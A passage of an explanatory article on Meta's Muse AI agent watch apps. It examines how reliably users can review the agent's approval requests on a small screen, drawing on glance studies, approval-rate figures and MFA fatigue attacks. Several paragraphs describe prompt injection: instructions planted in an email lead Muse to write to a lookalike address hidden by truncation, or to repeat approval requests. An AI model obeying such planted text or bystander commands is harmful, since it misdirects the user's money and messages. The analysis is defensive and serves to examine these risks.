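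Checking progress may be the best use of the watch apps. A job can run for hours in Meta's cloud, and the user mostly wants to know whether it has finished. The answer is short, and misreading it does little harm. But nobody has confirmed that the watch can check progress when the phone is left at home.

Diaz was also positive, writing that the apps brought Muse's "accurate, speedy assistance" to a convenient place. The convenience is plausible, but Muse's accuracy depends on the task. In September, PYMNTS found that it struggled with three basic errands.

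### AppleInsider's advice

In advice published on the day of the release, AppleInsider said all the potential benefits were "outweighed by the inherent risk associated with the tool". It also objected on privacy grounds.

This is mainly an argument against Muse, and its force depends on whether the reader already uses the agent. Someone who has never used it would have to connect email and other accounts before the watch app was much use, and connecting them creates most of the risk. For that person the advice was reasonable, and it looked better 11 days later, when NebuSec published its attack. Someone who already uses Muse on a phone takes on much less new risk by adding a watch, because the agent, the data and the permissions stay the same. The watch adds another way into the account, a greater chance of being overheard and, if approvals work there, a very small screen for judging them.

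TechRadar's writer liked the idea more but said it required "giving Muse total access to your personal life". That is an overstatement, since a cautious user could connect only a calendar, though Muse couldn't then do much of what Meta advertises. Watch users probably feel more pressure to connect other accounts, because they can't easily paste an email into the conversation and have to let Muse fetch it.

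*Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026), an article for the design magazine Wallpaper, placed Muse at the forefront of a "more immersive and intrusive" kind of AI. Bell was writing about Muse in general, but the watch apps make the agent harder to ignore because they can tap users on the wrist.

### Missing tests and usage figures

Mehta described the Wear OS app from a picture on X, not from using it. Radochia's week-long test was hands-on, but it took place on a phone and was published a month before the watch apps came out. It therefore doesn't cover basic facts about using the watch, such as how long a reply takes, how often dictation goes wrong or how much battery a call uses.

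There don't seem to be any public figures for use on watches either. Sensor Tower's estimate of 10.2 million downloads covers the period before the watch release. Later download counts won't show how many people use Muse on a watch, because the Apple Watch version comes with the iPhone app. An iPhone can install such apps on a paired watch automatically, so some people may have Muse on their watch without ever having opened it there. The two versions also share an App Store listing, and the star rating mostly reflects the phone app. According to MacRumors, Meta has also built Muse into Instagram, Facebook and other apps, and downloads of the Muse app don't count people who use it there.

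Meta doesn't appear to have announced any major update to the watch apps since 9 November.

### How long people look at a watch

People may be able to answer Muse's approval requests on a watch, but this is still unconfirmed. If they can, their last check before Muse spends money may be a look at the watch's small screen.

In *Smartwatch in vivo*, Pizza, Brown, McMillan and colleagues (2016) used wearable cameras to film 12 people using smartwatches in daily life. Over 34 days of recording, they captured 1,009 uses, which lasted about seven seconds on average. Half were just to check the time, but these made up only 14% of total usage time, so the other uses averaged about 12 seconds.

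A year later, the researchers analysed the same recordings again in *Situating Wearables* and found that people used the watch for significantly less time when in conversation than when alone. Someone who gets an approval request over lunch with a friend may therefore give it even less attention than usual.

Neither study tested Muse or any other AI agent. The sample was small, the watches are now a decade old, and the recordings show only what people usually did. People can look at a watch for longer, but an approval request has to hold the attention of someone used to looking for a few seconds and then lowering their arm.

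A few seconds can be enough to take in some kinds of information. In *Glanceable Visualization*, Blascheck, Besançon, Bezerianos and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare two values in small charts on a smartwatch. With bar charts, people needed less than 300 milliseconds on average. A watch could probably show at a glance that a price is below the user's limit, but the user has to read an email to judge whether it says the right thing.

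### What the user needs to see

Meta doesn't seem to have shown a full approval request on a watch, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on screen size.

| Action | What to check | Possible mistake | On a watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Full address, text, attachments | Muse writes to the wrong Sarah or attaches a private file | A one-line message fits, but a longer one needs scrolling |
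| Buying something | Item, size, shop, total price, delivery address | Muse orders the wrong size or sends it to an old address | The main facts fit if the request leaves out the product picture |
| Booking a table | Date, time, number of people, cancellation fee | Muse books the wrong Friday | Most of it fits on one screen |

Suppose Muse displays this request: "Pay $28.99 to Alder Straps for one black strap, 41 mm, including delivery to 18 Mill Lane, Salem, with the card ending 4471?" Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that speed, the 23-word request takes about six seconds to read, nearly the whole of an average watch use. That leaves the user about a second to notice a mistake, such as a 41 mm strap ordered for a 45 mm watch.

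A 120-word email takes about 30 seconds to read, plus scrolling time. That is more than four times as long as the average watch use in the 2016 recordings. Few people are likely to hold up an arm that long if the first screen has an "Allow" button.

It's less clear whether a small screen also makes text harder to understand. In *Evaluating the Readability of Privacy Policies in Mobile Environments* (Singh, Sumeeth and Miller, 2011), people filled in words missing from privacy policies, scoring 39% on a desktop screen and 19% on a phone-sized one. *Reading Content on Mobile Devices* (Moran, 2016) tested 276 people with ordinary articles and found no practical difference in comprehension, though they read difficult passages more slowly on phones. People may have got used to phones in the five years between the studies. Neither study used a watch, and most people have had little practice reading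 anything long on one.

Shortening the request may hide the part the user most needs to check. An attacker who plants instructions in an email might get Muse to write to an address that starts with a familiar name but ends with an unfamiliar domain. A phone can probably show the whole address, but if the watch cuts it off after 20 characters, the user sees only the familiar name.

How much detail someone needs also depends on how recently they made the request. Ana dictated her message to Dana seconds ago and knows roughly what it should say. If Muse asks her to approve a purchase from a plan she made three weeks earlier, she may need the price, the reason for the purchase and a reminder of the plan.

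### How often people say yes

The best recent figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from programming. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and follow from what the user asked for, so a careful person would also approve nearly everything. The worry is that someone who has approved dozens of good requests may miss a rare bad one. Anthropic cited inattentive approval as a reason for building a system that decides some cases automatically, and Meta's executives gave Axios a similar reason for not having Muse ask about every small step.

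Another Anthropic publication, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how people's habits change with experience. New users let the coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

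That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent on a large monitor, where the steps scroll past as they happen, but it would be very hard on a watch. These users were also mostly doing technical work at a computer, and nobody has shown that Muse's users approve requests at the same rate.

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 308 Android phone users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation.

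Better design can help a good deal, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a possibly insecure connection, while Firefox users clicked through a third of the equivalent warnings and a tenth of those about malware and phishing. The browsers differed in their users as well as their designs, so design can't explain the whole gap, but people clearly don't ignore every warning.

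Approving a login on a phone is the closest comparison to approving an action on a watch. Many companies send a request to an employee's phone when somebody signs in with the employee's password, and the employee taps to approve it. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee gives in. In September 2022, an Uber contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker got into the company's systems. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Microsoft, 2022) reports that about 1% of people accept a simple approval request on the first try.

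Microsoft addressed the problem by making people type in a number from the login screen, so that they couldn't approve a login they weren't looking at. In January 2023 it withdrew its Authenticator app from Apple Watch, saying the watch version was incompatible with the app's security features, and users had to go back to using their phones.

Muse's requests differ from these because a stranger can't normally trigger one just by knowing a password. But a planted instruction might lead the agent to ask repeatedly, perhaps with slightly different wording each time. It isn't known whether Meta limits how often Muse can repeat a request the user has refused.

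### Ways around the small screen

Watch approvals are useful when a delay matters, for example if a restaurant will hold a table for only ten minutes, because the user can see the request at once instead of leaving it unread on a phone in a bag. Speed is a weaker argument on safety, because Muse can't take the action until the user answers. An unread request may hold up a task for hours, but it won't cause a mistake such as sending an email to the wrong person.

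Another reply is that many actions don't need much scrutiny. Before Muse accepts a calendar invitation, the user only needs to see the event and the time, and can cancel later. A repeat order from the same shop at the same price is also fairly safe to approve at a glance. Meta could let users approve purchases under $20 from familiar shops on the watch and require the phone for the rest. Emails are harder to sort by risk, because even a one-line message can do a lot of damage if it goes to the wrong person.

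A watch app can also leave the decision to the phone. The Apple Watch app for Granola, an AI note-taking service, records a conversation, and the user reviews and edits the notes on an iPhone or computer moments later, 9to5Mac reported. Muse could handle large purchases in a similar way. The watch would show the shop, the price and a button to refuse, since a mistaken refusal can usually be corrected. The user would open the phone to read the details and approve.

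Handing a purchase over to the phone makes the watch less attractive, since someone out running without a phone couldn't finish it. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for anything expensive, and a smaller purchase, such as a $24 strap, can probably wait until the runner gets home.

Meta could test fairly cheaply whether people miss more errors when they approve actions on a watch than on a phone. It could send the same approval requests to one group on watches and another on phones, put a wrong address or price in a few of them, and count how many of these errors each group catches. No such test of Muse seems to be public.

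### Calls that other people can hear

Headphones keep Muse's half of a call private but do nothing about the user's half.

Other people's watches may also be transcribing nearby speech. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes two features that Apple has released for its latest watches to do this. Live Rewind transcribes the last 15 seconds, and Siri Recap covers conversations across the day. Siri then summarises them.

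Cox tried the features in a café for *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026), and the watch captured strangers' conversations. The summary included details such as other customers' holiday plans and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived, some of which Cox hadn't consciously heard. When Victoria Song tested Siri Recap for The Verge, it summarised TikTok videos playing on Song's phone as if they were part of Song's life.

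These tests didn't involve Muse, but they suggest a risk to its users. If Siri Recap picks up the sound of a TikTok video, it could presumably also pick up Muse reading out a bank balance at the next table. The details could then appear in a summary on a stranger's device, possibly without either person noticing. Apple removes information that identifies the speakers, which helps, but a description of someone's finances may contain a name or an address.

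During a call, the watch's microphone can also pick up a friend's remark or a station announcement, and it isn't clear whether Muse distinguishes the user's voice from other people's. If it doesn't, a bystander could say "Cancel my dentist's appointment" as a joke, and Muse might treat it as a request. Asking the user for approval first would prevent most of the serious mistakes.

### An unlocked watch

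A phone usually locks itself after a minute or so, but an Apple Watch with a passcode and wrist detection turned on stays unlocked until its owner takes it off. This protects well against a thief who picks up the watch from a bedside table, but less well against a child who taps it on a parent's wrist or a partner who uses it while the owner is asleep.

Someone who gets into most watch apps, such as a timer, can't do much harm. Muse can search a mailbox on other devices, and if it can do the same on the watch, a few taps might be enough to ask what a doctor wrote last week. Meta may require a further check on the watch, but no report of the release describes one.

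Approving an action also needs stronger protection than reading the weather. People paying in a shop with an Apple Watch have to press the side button twice, which makes an accidental payment unlikely. A similar step would suit Muse's purchases. It would show that somebody meant to approve the payment, but not that the person was the owner or had read the details.

For now, the simplest precautions are to set a passcode on the watch and leave wrist detection on. Owners can also hide notification details until they tap them, so that people nearby can't read the subject of an email, but they then need an extra tap to read Muse's request.

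### Health data and a Meta watch

By early December, some of the discussion had moved to watches that Meta might make itself. *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 3 December that the company was exploring larger handheld devices and watches built around Muse, without committing to a launch in 2027. Two days later, *Meta wants your health data next, and a watch gets it* (the5krunner, 2026) warned that Meta would add heart rate, sleep and stress data to what it already knows from Facebook and Instagram.

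That warning concerns a product that may never exist, but Muse can already get some of the data. An Apple Watch stores its heart-rate and sleep readings in the iPhone's Health app, and a user can let Muse read them by turning on its Health connector, whether or not Muse is on the watch. Anyone who doubts Meta's promise to keep such data away from its advertising systems can leave Health disconnected and still use Muse on the watch for email and reminders.
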